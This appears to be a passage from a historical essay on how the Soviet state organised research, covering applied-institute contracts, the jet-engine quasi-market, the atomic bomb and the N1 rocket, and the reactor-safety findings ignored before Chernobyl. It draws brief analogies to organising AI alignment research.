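Fewer results reached use than the reports implied. Cocks estimates that no more than 30 to 50% of completed research and development entered production, and that some of the rest arrived so late that it was already obsolete. In the Academy's Siberian Division, the share of recommended results that were not put into practice rose from nearly 25% in the early 1960s to 40% a decade later. Martens reports a survey of 300 scientific organisations which found that about 80% of the work put to use was used at only one or two enterprises.

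These figures are weaker evidence against the research than they seem. Much research goes unused in every country, and Soviet factories had good reasons to refuse even excellent designs. New machinery interrupted production, which put the monthly bonus at risk, and if it worked, the planners might raise the next target. Projects also became obsolete while they waited for permission. This happened to about 40% of the nearly 700 Siberian projects that the Division proposed between 1960 and 1970 and nobody introduced. The figures show that the institutes' reports were a bad guide to what the country gained, but not how much of the unused work was sound. The planners had no good way to find that out.

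### What contracts changed

One remedy, introduced in 1961, was to make applied institutes earn their income from contracts with the enterprises that would use their results. The possibility of losing customers should have put pressure on the institutes, but the first model contract protected them from most of it. Enterprises had to pay for unsuccessful work, and the payment for successful work didn't depend on whether the result had any value.

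Stricter rules introduced in 1969 required the customer to state where and how it would use the result. Outside experts could judge the work against agreed technical standards, and a customer that lost faith in a project could stop it and pay only the expenses so far. On paper, this came close to independent verification, but it applied mainly to work that crossed ministerial boundaries, since each ministry made its own rules for its internal research.

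Contracts changed who worked with whom. By 1976 they covered about 80% of university research, and by the middle of the decade they provided 12% of the Academy's resources and almost 40% of the Ukrainian Academy's research spending. Martens judges this an administrative success that left the old problems in place. Most contracts dealt with petty topics, and most ran for only a year. Because an enterprise's success still depended mainly on its output plan, enterprises avoided commissioning anything that could endanger production. Both sides therefore tended to look for modest results that would satisfy their own indicators.

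Soviet organisations also could earn little by sharing a good result. A factory in Riga spent more than 300,000 roubles developing a plastic part for electric motors. When it passed the technology on, the rules let it charge at most 7,000 roubles, although some users saved over 200,000 a year. Reformers proposed a "socialist licence" that would have let inventing organisations sell their technology, but a prominent jurist declared the idea incompatible with socialist economics, and the new rules left it out.

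Another remedy put institutes and factories under one management, in "science-production associations." Soviet writers claimed that these associations used 40 to 50% of their completed research, compared with 15% at independent institutes. Cocks found the record more mixed, and systematic data were lacking. In several associations the factory took over. One electrical ceramics association devoted more than 90% of its work plan to routine production while its research results piled up unused. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of jobs with several tasks would predict this, because output was much easier to measure than research.

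The most enterprising solution was Fakel ("The Torch"), a consulting firm that some young scientists in Novosibirsk set up outside the plan in 1966. It started in a university dormitory with no budget and no paid staff. It hired specialists to work in their spare time and rented laboratories outside working hours. By June 1970 Fakel had taken in 3.5 million roubles from 263 contracts and reportedly saved its customers ten times as much, though that figure, like other claimed economic effects, is suspect. The Academy's Siberian leadership supported Fakel, but the firm came under political attack and closed in 1971.

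### Rival inventors of the jet engine

Military aviation provides better evidence that Soviet researchers could do good work when officials let them compete. Harrison's earlier archival study, *A Soviet Quasi-Market for Inventions* (2005), traced 18 major Soviet projects in jet and rocket propulsion for aircraft between 1932 and 1946. In the 1930s nobody knew for certain that a jet engine would work, and the designers understood the problem better than the officials who funded them, so the officials couldn't write a sensible plan. Instead, designers proposed their own projects and competed for money from the army and the industrial ministries. Harrison calls this a quasi-market because it worked somewhat like a market but existed only as long as the state allowed it.

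Arkhip Liulka, who designed the first Soviet turbojet, had to seek support for the idea repeatedly. His institute in Kharkov refused to back him directly, so he went to Moscow and eventually persuaded a minister to offer him facilities. When the air force money he expected failed to arrive, he wrote to the prime minister. He finally received proper funding at the end of 1939, lost it when Germany invaded, and in May 1942 asked Stalin to let him return to the turbojet. Appeals like this usually failed, but Liulka's succeeded. He also benefited from having several possible patrons, so one refusal did not end the project.

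Harrison argues that designers worked so hard for rewards the state could take back at any time because they wanted to be first. Other specialists decided who deserved the credit for an invention, and the state could not easily take that credit away. Some designers hid their progress from rivals for fear of losing it, and many were reluctant to copy foreign work. Once German and British engines had made it impossible to be first, the government offered large cash prizes. In 1948 Liulka received 600,000 roubles, 100 times his monthly salary in 1946. The prizes are consistent with Harrison's explanation, but a government in a hurry to catch up might have paid them even if he were wrong.

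The competition was wasteful and sometimes dangerous. Officials often kept paying for weak projects because they had already spent so much on them. In 1942 the director of the main rocket institute complained that one department had 26 topics for 10 engineers, partly because it accepted whatever people proposed. Rivals also made political accusations against each other. During the purge of 1937–38 the head of a small rocket bureau sent Stalin slanderous allegations about the director of the larger institute. The police arrested the director and several of his colleagues, including Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, and the authorities executed the designer of a successful rocket weapon. Later they imprisoned the accuser too. Rivals had every reason to look for faults in each other's work, but they could win by calling an opponent a saboteur, without showing that the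 opponent's engine didn't work.

The quasi-market also failed to put the Soviet Union ahead. By 1945 Liulka had got roughly as far as the British inventor Frank Whittle had in 1939, and the first Soviet jet fighter to enter serial production, the MiG-15, used engines of Rolls-Royce design. But the whole effort can hardly have cost more than $10 million, while Germany spent about $2 billion developing the V-2 rocket. For that money, a poorer country kept several lines of research going and trained people who could quickly use foreign engines when they arrived.

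Between 1944 and 1946, once designers had learned from those engines what worked, the government ended the quasi-market. The aircraft industry's plan for 1947 listed 48 engine projects, each with its own decree, technical targets and deadline. Detailed planning made more sense by then, because everyone knew that the goal was attainable and roughly how to reach it. Alignment researchers are closer to the position of the designers in the 1930s.

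### The plan or the room it left

Soviet mathematics and theoretical physics were among the strongest in the world. Andrei Kolmogorov gave probability theory its modern foundations in 1933, and in 1941 Lev Landau published a theory of superfluid helium that later helped win him a Nobel Prize. Theorists needed salaries, students and journals from the state, but they did not have to wait for a factory to deliver equipment or for a ministry to approve the next step. Any competent reader could also check a proof, so it was hard to pass off a flawed one as evidence that the plan had been fulfilled.

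Vaganov argues more generally that scientists organised themselves well enough to make up for some of the plan's defects. One of his examples is Alexei Ekimov, who shared the 2023 Nobel prize in chemistry for work he published in 1981 while at a state optical institute. But a list of prizewinners is weak evidence about a whole system, because it leaves out the people whose work the plan stifled and doesn't show what the winners would have done with more freedom.

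The plan's weak control over what people did was sometimes useful. Harrison reports that designers diverted resources from approved work, then used the early results to ask for official support. He also repeats a popular anecdote in which the physicist Abram Ioffe hides an unauthorised atomic physics laboratory from party inspectors behind a door marked "Stockroom," but his source is a collection of Russian jokes, so it is no better as evidence than the story of the giant nail.

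Still, the planners deserve some of the credit. They paid for the institutes, trained the people in them, and sometimes picked a good topic. Landau's theory explained Kapitsa's experiments on liquid helium, and the government had ordered Kapitsa to stay in low-temperature physics. The evidence fits a division of labour in which the state supplied the means and occasionally a broad field, while the scientists found the particular problems. Vernadsky had asked for something close to this in 1917, when he wrote that the state should provide resources and set tasks but let scientists organise their own work.

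Scientists' freedom to work around the plan depended on the leadership's indifference to the answer, as geneticists found when it sided with Lysenko. Vaganov also lists sociology, psychology, cosmology and cybernetics as fields the country lost before 1960, though some partly recovered later.

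## The Soviet atomic bomb and the N1 moon rocket

The atomic bomb is the strongest Soviet evidence that research by command can succeed. At the end of the Second World War, the Soviet Union had lost 26 or 27 million people and had no known source of enough uranium. Four years later, on 29 August 1949, its physicists exploded a plutonium bomb with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. In the 1960s the Soviet Union also tried to build a rocket, the N1, to send cosmonauts to the moon, but all four launches failed. Success was easy to check in both projects, so a checkable outcome is not enough to explain why only the bomb succeeded.

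### The Special Committee

Stalin approved a small uranium project in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov soon took charge of it. As late as May 1945, Kurchatov and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, wanted only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima, a decree of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) created a Special Committee to build a bomb, with Beria as chairman. Only two of its nine members, Kurchatov and Kapitsa, were scientists.

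The decree gave the committee its own staff and bank account, and authority over everything from uranium mines to the finished weapon. A Technical Council of eleven members, most of them scientists, examined technical proposals before they reached Beria. Other organisations could not interfere in the work, or even ask about it, without special permission. This spared the project the dozens of approvals that slowed civilian research, but it also excluded outside critics.

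Stalin told Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like," according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of the Stanford historian David Holloway's book of that name. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway gave official figures showing that more than 600,000 people worked on the project in 1951. About 200,000 mined uranium in Eastern Europe, over 100,000 looked for it or mined it in the Soviet Union, more than 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 staffed the laboratories and plants. The weapon designers had their own secret town at Sarov. Prisoners mined uranium in Central Asia and constructed the building for the plutonium reactor near Chelyabinsk, in the Urals. A review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books quotes him as saying that very few of the miners were freed even after serving their sentences.

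Beria kept a police representative in every nuclear plant. One of them told Yulii Khariton, who ran the weapons laboratory, that he had received many letters denouncing Khariton but believed none of them. The physicists told a story that Beria had listed punishments in case the first test failed and, after it succeeded, crossed out "execution" and wrote in the country's highest honour. The review presents a list of people to arrest as fact. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that nobody had ever found the list in the story and that he didn't think it was real, though the story shows what the scientists believed would happen to them if they failed.

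Many of them worked not only out of fear but also because they thought the country needed a bomb to defend itself and wanted to prove the worth of Soviet science. Scientists could also quietly decline to join, as the young physicist Andrei Sakharov did more than once before he began work on the hydrogen bomb. The prisoners had no such choice, but for the leading physicists this was not strictly command research.

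### Why the reports stayed honest

Late in 1945 Kapitsa complained to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who could wave the baton but couldn't read the score. Kapitsa was out of the project by the middle of 1946, but the problem he described was real, because Beria had to judge the work of physicists without knowing any physics.

Beria managed by distrusting the scientists. When Kurchatov's team started its experimental reactor in December 1946, Beria asked how he could be sure it was running. At the plutonium plant, he asked the physicist Anatoly Alexandrov how he knew that a piece of metal was really plutonium. Alexandrov told him to feel it, because plutonium is warm. Beria said Alexandrov could have heated it. Alexandrov invited him to stay all night and see whether it cooled, but Beria walked off. Shortly after the 1949 test, Beria drove over to a physicist who had watched an American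 test in the Pacific three years earlier and asked whether this one had looked the same. These checks were crude, but a better report would not have been enough to pass them.

Stalin also received bad news about the bomb project. Kurchatov's first schedule called for a bomb in 1947. Engineers then had to close the first plutonium reactor for a year, and the enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Beria wrote to Stalin that the project could not meet its dates, and they slipped by two years. The tank factory at Chelyabinsk could hide a shortfall by counting next month's tanks, but there was little point in falsely reporting a finished bomb, because Stalin would then want to see it explode.

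The decree had also put Beria in charge of espionage, which gave him a second source of information. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Beria didn't trust his spies either, because he had long suspected that their reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste resources. Khariton's group rechecked everything Fuchs had sent.

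Kurchatov could read the stolen material but couldn't tell most of his colleagues about it, so he presented ideas from it as his own suggestions in meetings. Many physicists assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problem. This secrecy had the useful side effect that most of these researchers could not behave like Prendergast's yes-men, because they didn't know there was an expected answer. Kurchatov and Khariton did know, and under pressure to finish quickly, they chose to copy the American design. The stolen description was therefore a less independent check on the final bomb than on the early physics.

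The hydrogen bomb is a better example of one group checking another. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an early American concept for it, and the Soviet leadership set two groups to work. Only the group under the theorist Yakov Zeldovich received the stolen material. Igor Tamm led the other group, which included Sakharov. Kurchatov asked Tamm to check Zeldovich's calculations, and Tamm's group concluded that the design wouldn't work. The American ideas had indeed been misleading. Sakharov then proposed a different design, with alternating layers of fissile material and fusion fuel, and both groups helped to develop it. It yielded about 400 kilotons in August 1953. If both groups had received the stolen material, they might well have agreed on the wrong design.

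Members of Tamm's group could also say that a calculation was wrong without the accusations of sabotage that rival rocket designers had made in the 1930s. The bomb gave physicists unusual protection. After the war, party philosophers renewed their attacks on modern physics, but the authorities suppressed the campaign because they needed the physicists. When a party commission investigated the weapons physicist Lev Altshuler for criticising Lysenko, Khariton told Beria that the laboratory needed him. Beria asked whether it really did, then left him alone. The Jewish physicists on the project were safe during the antisemitic campaign of Stalin's last months, and Lev Landau remarked that the bomb had for the first time proved to be a defensive weapon.

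Khariton was Jewish and had a Cambridge doctorate. Lenin had exiled his father, and his mother lived in Jerusalem. Egorov and Sonin's reasoning implies that a nervous ruler would have preferred someone less able. Beria chose Khariton anyway and had the police watch him. This arrangement worked while Beria needed a result that only able people could produce. He had no similar need for geneticists, and they received no such protection.

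### Radiation at Mayak

The project was much less careful with the people who made the plutonium. The Mayak complex near Chelyabinsk included reactors, a radiochemical plant that separated plutonium from irradiated uranium, and a plant that processed the plutonium. Men who started work at one of its main plants between 1948 and 1958 received an average total gamma-ray dose of 0.91 gray, and women 0.65 gray. (The gray measures how much radiation energy the body absorbs.) A radiation worker exposed at the limit that international guidelines now recommend would take about 45 years to reach the men's average. One man in a hundred received more than 3.9 gray, a dose that would kill roughly half of an untreated group if received all at once. Many workers also inhaled plutonium, but measurements of the plutonium in their bodies exist for only 30% of them.

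Depending on the facility, 6 to 28% of the workers who joined during that decade developed chronic radiation sickness, which follows prolonged exposure to high doses. *Mortality among workers with chronic radiation sickness*, which draws on a registry of these patients, reports no cases among people who started after 1958.

Managers could not claim for long that they didn't know about the sickness. Mayak had a radiation protection programme from the start, which measured exposures and gave medical examinations to more than 95% of its radiation workers, and its doctors recognised the sickness early. The cases eventually stopped, so conditions must have improved. The doctors may have persuaded the managers to act, or conditions may have improved because by 1958 the rush to build the first bombs was over and the engineers had ten years of experience with the plant. The figures fit both explanations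 equally well, and because they combine the whole decade, they don't show when the improvement began.

People outside the plant were no safer. In 1949 Mayak began discharging radioactive waste into the Techa, a river that villagers downstream drank from. In 1957 a waste tank exploded and contaminated a long strip of countryside. The first bomb test exposed more than 25,000 people downwind to significant doses of fallout. The authorities evacuated many people before the 1953 test, but only at the last minute.

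All this happened under Beria, who had demanded proof that a piece of metal was plutonium. A failed test would have been obvious to him at once, whereas a cancer might take decades to appear and would be hard to trace to the plant. The villagers also had no right to information about it. Secrecy and a powerful superior did not prevent honest reports about whether the bomb worked, but they gave nobody outside the project a way to insist on safety. The ministry that grew out of the project later also ran civilian power reactors.

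### The missing test stand

Sergei Korolev, whose design bureau had launched the first satellite and the first man into space, led the work on the N1. A decree in May 1961 ordered him to produce the rocket in 1965. Another in April 1962 limited him to a design study, and a third that September restored the project and the 1965 deadline. His engineers had three years to build an assembly plant on the Kazakh steppe, learn a new way to weld the tanks, and house the workforce.

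Boris Chertok, one of Korolev's deputies, admits in *Rockets and People*, his memoir, which NASA published in English, that the designers helped to write these deadlines and knew they were unrealistic. Vladimir Barmin, who was in charge of the launch site, pointed out that the decree allowed him to certify it as late as 31 December 1965, which would leave Korolev "zero point zero seconds" to prepare and launch the rocket that year. Korolev replied to such complaints that nobody had given the designers the right to change the dates. Chertok recalls that under Stalin a broken promise could cost an official his life, and that the same officials now signed promises they couldn't keep. Fear doesn't seem to have made the earlier promises more realistic, since Kurchatov's first dates for the bomb were also hopeless, but Beria got those dates changed.

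While officials were drafting the September decree, someone removed from it a stand for firing the whole first stage on the ground. Korolev agreed, hoping that tests of single engines on existing stands would be enough. Leonid Voskresenskiy, his deputy for testing, demanded stands for every complete stage, and Gleb Tabakov, who directed the main institute for rocket-engine tests, supported him. But the first stage was too large to transport, so firing it at Tabakov's institute would have meant building another factory there. Converting one of the two launch pads into a test stand instead would also have taken time and money. Schedule pressure was therefore only part of the reason for the decision, though it made each alternative harder to accept.

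The N1 was planned with 24 first-stage engines but flew with 30. If each engine works 99% of the time and failures are independent, all 30 will work on about 74% of flights (0.99³⁰). Designers can allow for this by letting the rocket fly with an engine or two shut down. But single-engine tests can't reveal faults that appear only when all the engines shake the same structure and draw propellant through connected pipes. The N1's large engine cluster and complicated propellant system had such faults, and the engineers found them in flight.

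The first N1 launched on 21 February 1969 and failed after 68.7 seconds, according to RussianSpaceWeb. The second fell back onto its launch pad on 3 July, less than three weeks before American astronauts landed on the moon. The third and fourth launches failed in June 1971 and November 1972, and the government cancelled the lunar programme in May 1974, when a fifth rocket was almost ready. The first launch had come more than three years after the deadline, even though the engineers had gone without the test.

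The Americans fired the Saturn V's first stage on the ground, flew the complete rocket twice without a crew, and then added new steps one flight at a time. They also made terrible mistakes, and after a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967, they spent 20 months making their spacecraft safer. Chertok admired the Americans' gradual approach. His own bureau had made a similar proposal in 1962, to fly the N1's upper stages first as a smaller rocket, but it could not persuade the expert commission or the military.

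### Rival designers and weak judges

Central command alone does not explain the N1's failure. *Fighting Each Other* (Siddiqi, 2014) describes powerful designers competing for contracts from officials who lacked the expertise to compare their proposals. The officials often approved several projects for the same purpose for fear of offending a designer's patrons. Designers exaggerated what their machines could do and warned that the Americans were ahead.

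The worst quarrel was between Korolev and Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines. Korolev wanted engines that burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which is efficient and not toxic. Glushko preferred nitrogen tetroxide and a hydrazine fuel, which are poisonous but ignite on contact and suit missiles that must stand ready for launch. Each produced his own cost estimates and claimed that American practice supported him. In July 1962 a commission under Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Academy of Sciences, voted unanimously for Korolev's choice. Glushko refused to make the engines. Khrushchev invited both men to his country house but failed to reconcile them, and the work went to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau had never flown a rocket engine.

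The N1's critics didn't help much. Glushko warned that the rocket would fail, but he was also offering his engines to Korolev's rivals, which made his warnings easy to dismiss. Voskresenskiy and Tabakov had less to gain and made the more useful objection. Neither had the power to delay the project until somebody answered it.

The N1 was also short of money. Unlike Stalin's bomb project, it faced indifference from the armed forces, which saw little use for so large a rocket. By April 1964 Korolev was complaining that they had practically stopped paying for construction at the launch site. The country also entered the moon race late, more than three years after President Kennedy announced the American goal in 1961, and Smithsonian Magazine counts this delay among the main causes of the Soviet defeat.

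### Catching up and exploring

The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) offers a broader explanation for such a mixed record in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*. He argues that central direction is good at catching up with a known technology and bad at exploring an unknown one. Planners can run standardised operations, but when nobody knows which approach will work, they lack the local knowledge to choose, so many people need to be free to try different things. Frey contrasts the centrally controlled Soviet electronics centre at Zelenograd with Silicon Valley. He finds a milder version of the same problem in Japan, where industry excelled at improving production but stalled when the focus of innovation moved to software.

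Soviet weapons design partly supports him. *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition* (Alexander, 1982) found that designers had strong reasons to avoid advanced technology, and that most weapons, with important exceptions, improved by small steps. The first Soviet atomic bomb also supports him, since Kurchatov knew such a bomb worked and had a description of one. But Carnegie Quarterly reports an estimate that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without stolen information. If this is right, espionage saved two or three years, and the rest of the achievement depended on good physicists and enormous resources.

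The hydrogen bomb fits less well, because the stolen design was a dead end and Soviet physicists had to find alternatives. By 1955 they had tested a two-stage weapon that resembled the American one, apparently without copying it, though they knew from American tests that very powerful bombs were possible. The N1 is awkward for Frey in the opposite way, because the Soviet Union failed to catch up even though the goal was clear and the Americans had flown a suitable rocket by 1967. Frey could fairly reply that the N1 suffered from too little central direction, so it is a poor test of what a determined central authority can do.

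The most serious counterexample is the Manhattan Project, which the US Army ran under General Leslie Groves. Nobody had built an atomic bomb before, yet the project took about four years, roughly as long as the Soviet crash programme. It explored by funding several methods at once, with some engineers pursuing different ways to enrich uranium while others built reactors to make plutonium. In 1944 the scientists at Los Alamos discovered that reactor plutonium was unsuitable for the simple gun-type bomb they had planned, and reorganised the laboratory around a much harder design that used explosives to compress the metal.

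A weaker form of Frey's argument is compatible with this case, because scientists had done some of the most important exploratory work before anyone ordered a bomb. Physicists in several countries published freely on nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940. In Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need only kilograms of enriched uranium, and a committee of physicists then checked whether they were right. In the Soviet Union, Zeldovich and Khariton reached a similar figure with the help of a published paper by Peierls. The American government already had good evidence that a bomb was possible when it committed to building one.

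Advocates of a Manhattan Project for AI can cite the original as a case in which a central authority successfully organised exploration. But Groves's scientists could settle their doubts about the plutonium design by exploding a test device in the New Mexico desert in July 1945. Alignment researchers have neither a working solution to copy nor a single test that could confirm they had found one.

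## Soviet reactor safety research before Chernobyl

The organisation that built the Soviet bomb became the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which later also designed reactors to generate electricity. One of these reactors exploded at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The ministry's research on reactor safety is the closest historical match for an alignment institute that answers to a single leader. Its researchers had to supply evidence that a reactor would not run out of control, and the organisation that had designed and promoted the reactor decided whether the evidence was good enough. The researchers found both flaws that destroyed the Chernobyl reactor, the second more than two years before the accident.

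### A ministry that judged its own reactors

The ministry ran the country's nuclear weapons complex. Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl who later investigated the accident, told Nuclear Engineering International that the ministry had its own closed cities, factories and construction firms, and that most of the country's Nobel laureates worked in its institutes. He admired its achievements but thought its "absolute immunity from external oversight, criticism or competition" had made it arrogant.

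Two institutes under one Soviet ministry were responsible for the RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl. The Kurchatov Institute in Moscow supervised the physics, and the design bureau NIKIET designed the reactor. A different ministry, the Ministry of Power, ran the plant, so the operators did not work for the organisation that understood the reactor best.

Until 1984, the Soviet nuclear safety regulator was a division of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building. According to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency known as INSAG-7, the regulator did not act as an independent check. An annex by a Soviet commission under Steinberg gives an example. Designers had to list every way a new plant violated the safety regulations and get the regulator's permission for each violation. The regulator approved the safety report for Chernobyl's third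 and fourth reactors in 1975, although the report contained no such list. Steinberg's commission later found violations of nine articles of the regulations. Because these had not been listed, nobody had worked out how to compensate for them.

### How a shutdown could raise the power

The core of an RBMK is a stack of graphite seven metres high and nearly twelve metres across, with about 1,660 vertical tubes of uranium fuel running through it. When uranium nuclei split, they release neutrons that split more nuclei. The graphite slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split nuclei, and water flowing through the tubes carries off the heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons. When it boils, less water remains in the core to absorb neutrons, but the graphite still slows them, so the chain reaction speeds up and boils more water. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids and this effect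 a positive void coefficient. In the most common type of Western reactor, the water that cools the core also slows the neutrons, so boiling weakens the reaction.

Reactivity measures how far a chain reaction is above or below the level at which it just sustains itself. The danger of positive reactivity depends on how it compares with β, the small fraction of neutrons that appear seconds after a nucleus splits instead of immediately. If reactivity is below β, the reaction can grow only as fast as the late neutrons arrive, which gives the control system time to respond. Above β, the immediate neutrons are enough to make the reaction grow, and power can multiply within a second. The RBMK's designers had calculated that if the core lost its water, reactivity would rise to 2β, already above this threshold, and then turn negative, shutting the reactor down. Calculations in 1980 and 1985 gave a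 rise of 5β and no shutdown.

The second flaw was in the control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction when operators lower them into the core. Below the absorbing part of each rod hung a length of graphite, which kept water out of the channel when the absorber was up and made the rod more effective. But the graphite was shorter than the core. When a rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water remained beneath the graphite, and as the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up. The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second, so they took about three seconds to clear the water and 18 seconds to go all the way in.

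Rods that were already partly inserted were safer, because their absorbers began to slow the reaction at once. The effect of a shutdown therefore depended on how much absorber was already in the core. Operators expressed this amount as an equivalent number of fully inserted rods, called the operating reactivity margin. Calculations after the accident showed that with a margin of about 30 rods, an emergency shutdown slowed the reaction strongly. With 15 rods, it had only a weak effect for the first six seconds, and with seven rods, it sped the reaction up for the first eight seconds.

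### What the researchers found

The first RBMK, near Leningrad, started up in 1973, and measurements there contradicted the design documents, which gave a negative void coefficient. The coefficient was slightly negative with fresh fuel, but the void effect rose to about +5β as the fuel aged and operators removed the extra absorbers that a fresh core needs. Steinberg's commission attributed this to the designers' economic goal of getting as much energy as possible from each load of fuel.

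On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel at the Leningrad plant broke, and the reactor released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect. But in May 1976 a ministry commission described the effect of steam on the reaction as an unresolved problem, and the Kurchatov Institute called for an additional, faster shutdown system. Chernobyl NPP's own history, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, concludes that experts had named the main causes of the 1986 accident ten years before it happened.

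The ministry acted on part of this by switching to more highly enriched fuel and adding an automatic system to keep the power even across the core. But the void effect again approached +5β as the new fuel aged, and the faster shutdown system did not arrive until after Chernobyl. Another new rule required operators to shut down a reactor if its margin fell below 15 rods. An article in Nuclear Engineering International reports that they understood this as a way to keep the power evenly distributed. They had no document explaining that a low margin could make the emergency system raise the reactor's power instead of lowering it, and nobody told them what had really happened at Leningrad.

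Researchers measured the rod effect late in 1983, during start-up tests at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's fourth reactor, which later exploded. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown might increase reactivity, and that a more thorough analysis would probably "reveal other dangerous situations". It proposed better rods, a careful study of accident conditions and, in the meantime, a limit on how many rods operators could raise fully.

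NIKIET sent its own letter on 2 February 1984 to senior officials and the directors of four nuclear plants, including Chernobyl. The letter, as translated on the history website Forgotten Chernobyl, clearly explains the cause of the effect and suggests several remedies, such as a longer joint between absorber and graphite that would leave no water at the bottom of the core. But a busy director could easily have found it reassuring. The largest effect in the tests was only 0.03β, and it had never appeared when all the rods went in together, because some were always partly inserted. NIKIET's deputy head wrote that "we deal with a known phenomenon" and that work on the remedies was under way.

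The interim measure in this letter would not have helped much. NIKIET suggested that operators fully raise no more than 150 of the 211 rods and keep the others at least half a metre inside the core. At that minimum depth, the other 61 rods would have had a combined length of about 30 metres in the core, equivalent to roughly four fully inserted rods in a seven-metre core. Steinberg's commission estimated that the proposal would have permitted a margin of three to five rods, far below the existing limit of 15. The plants didn't adopt the measure, and NIKIET made none of the design changes it had promised. INSAG-7 states that "apparently the matter was forgotten".

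### Why the findings seemed unimportant

INSAG-7 mentions a widespread belief that the dangerous combination of conditions would never occur. Years of operation without accidents had encouraged such confidence. A. K. Kalugin, a specialist at the Kurchatov Institute, later wrote that the good record of Soviet military reactors had convinced people that writing correct instructions was enough to guarantee safety.

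The operating record was too short to justify this confidence. Soviet pressure-tube reactors, the family that includes the RBMK, had run for about 580 reactor-years by 1991. Even if nothing had gone wrong, that record would have shown, by the 3/*n* rule, only that serious accidents happened less than about once in 190 reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of fifteen reactors would have a serious accident about every 13 years.

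Nobody had measured or calculated the void effect at less than half power, where a small change in power has a much larger effect on the amount of steam. Three-dimensional models of the reactor became available only shortly before the accident, partly because Soviet computers were outdated. Researchers had measured a rod effect of 0.03β in favourable conditions and knew that steam could add 5β, but apparently no one had calculated what would happen if the rod effect triggered the steam effect at low power. The ministry knew about both flaws but did not know that together they could destroy a reactor.

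The obvious next step was to investigate, and the Kurchatov Institute had proposed such a study in 1983. Producing safety knowledge is a different task from acting on it, but here the failure to act also cut short research that might have shown managers why they needed to. The same could happen at an AI developer even if all its researchers were honest. They might find a small fault in a test and report it accurately, but their managers might file it as a known issue because it had never caused trouble in ordinary use.

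Several Kurchatov scientists had expressed concern about the RBMK, according to the historian David Marples, quoted in Russian Life (2016). Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who planned the test on the night of the accident, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International in 1995 that a Kurchatov researcher named Ivanov had calculated the true void effect years earlier, but administrators had not believed him. He also wrote that another researcher, Volkov, had spoken out and was soon retired on an invalidity pension. Dyatlov went to prison for the accident and had a strong motive to blame the designers. Steinberg's commission confirms that Volkov gave a warning, but the letters it cites date from May 1986, after the explosion.

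Operators had missed a warning too. Dyatlov recalled that alarms for rising power had sometimes gone off just after an emergency shutdown and that operators had dismissed them as false. Volkov mentioned the same unexplained signals in a 1987 report and criticised the Ministry of Power for not demanding an investigation.

### Thirteen possible causes

The operators at Chernobyl's fourth reactor were testing whether a turbine still spinning after a power failure could keep the cooling pumps running. During the preparations, the reactor's power dropped almost to zero. To raise it, the operators withdrew control rods until the margin was down to about eight rods. The control desk had no gauge for the margin, and the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres away and took 10 to 15 minutes.

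The operators ran the test at 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700. Thirty-six seconds after it began, one of them pressed the emergency shutdown button. Alarms for rapidly rising power went off three seconds later. Later calculations suggest that power rose by a factor of several tens in about five seconds. Fuel channels burst, and the pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne cover off the reactor.

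Volkov headed the Kurchatov Institute's group on the safety of RBMK plants. Five days after the explosion, he wrote to the institute's director, Anatoly Alexandrov, that the design of the core was to blame, not the operators. On 9 May he wrote to the country's leaders as well. Later that month, experts from the Ministry of Power, which had its own reasons to blame the reactor, also blamed the control rods and the void coefficient.

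The Kurchatov Institute then investigated the accident as a good safety institute should. It listed 13 possible causes, including sabotage, hydrogen explosions, burst pipes and failing pumps, and compared the expected effects of each with the instrument recordings. A burst pipe, for example, would have changed the pressure and water level in ways that the instruments did not record. Only the rod effect was consistent with the data. Steinberg dates this review to May and June 1986, although the institute approved its written report only after the Soviet Union had given its public account in August. The report included the finding about the rod effect, but also repeated the official formula that the primary cause was "an extremely improbable combination of violations" by the staff.

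### The account given in Vienna

In June 1986 Alexandrov chaired two meetings of an interdepartmental council, which blamed the accident solely on the operators' mistakes. He was in effect judging his own institute's work. According to *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020), however, Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's investigation, told the Politburo on 3 July that RBMK reactors were "potentially dangerous". He said that the ministry, NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute shared responsibility, and reported 381 emergency shutdowns at RBMK stations during one five-year plan.

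Steinberg recalls that the Politburo emphasized the designers' errors, but the record is less favourable to both the designers and the operators than he suggests. In the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986*, Shcherbina cites serious design flaws but calls the operators' mistakes the key cause. In other notes of the session at the archive, a speaker rebukes Alexander Meshkov, the ministry's first deputy minister, for doing nothing about an unreliable reactor and asks why nobody had funded theoretical studies.

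A news report from that July, Papers Past's *‘Gross breaches’ caused accident*, lists four officials whom the Politburo sacked, including the chairman of the safety regulator, NIKIET's deputy director and Meshkov. So the leadership punished some of those responsible for the design, but it kept the investigators' criticism of the ministries secret from the public.

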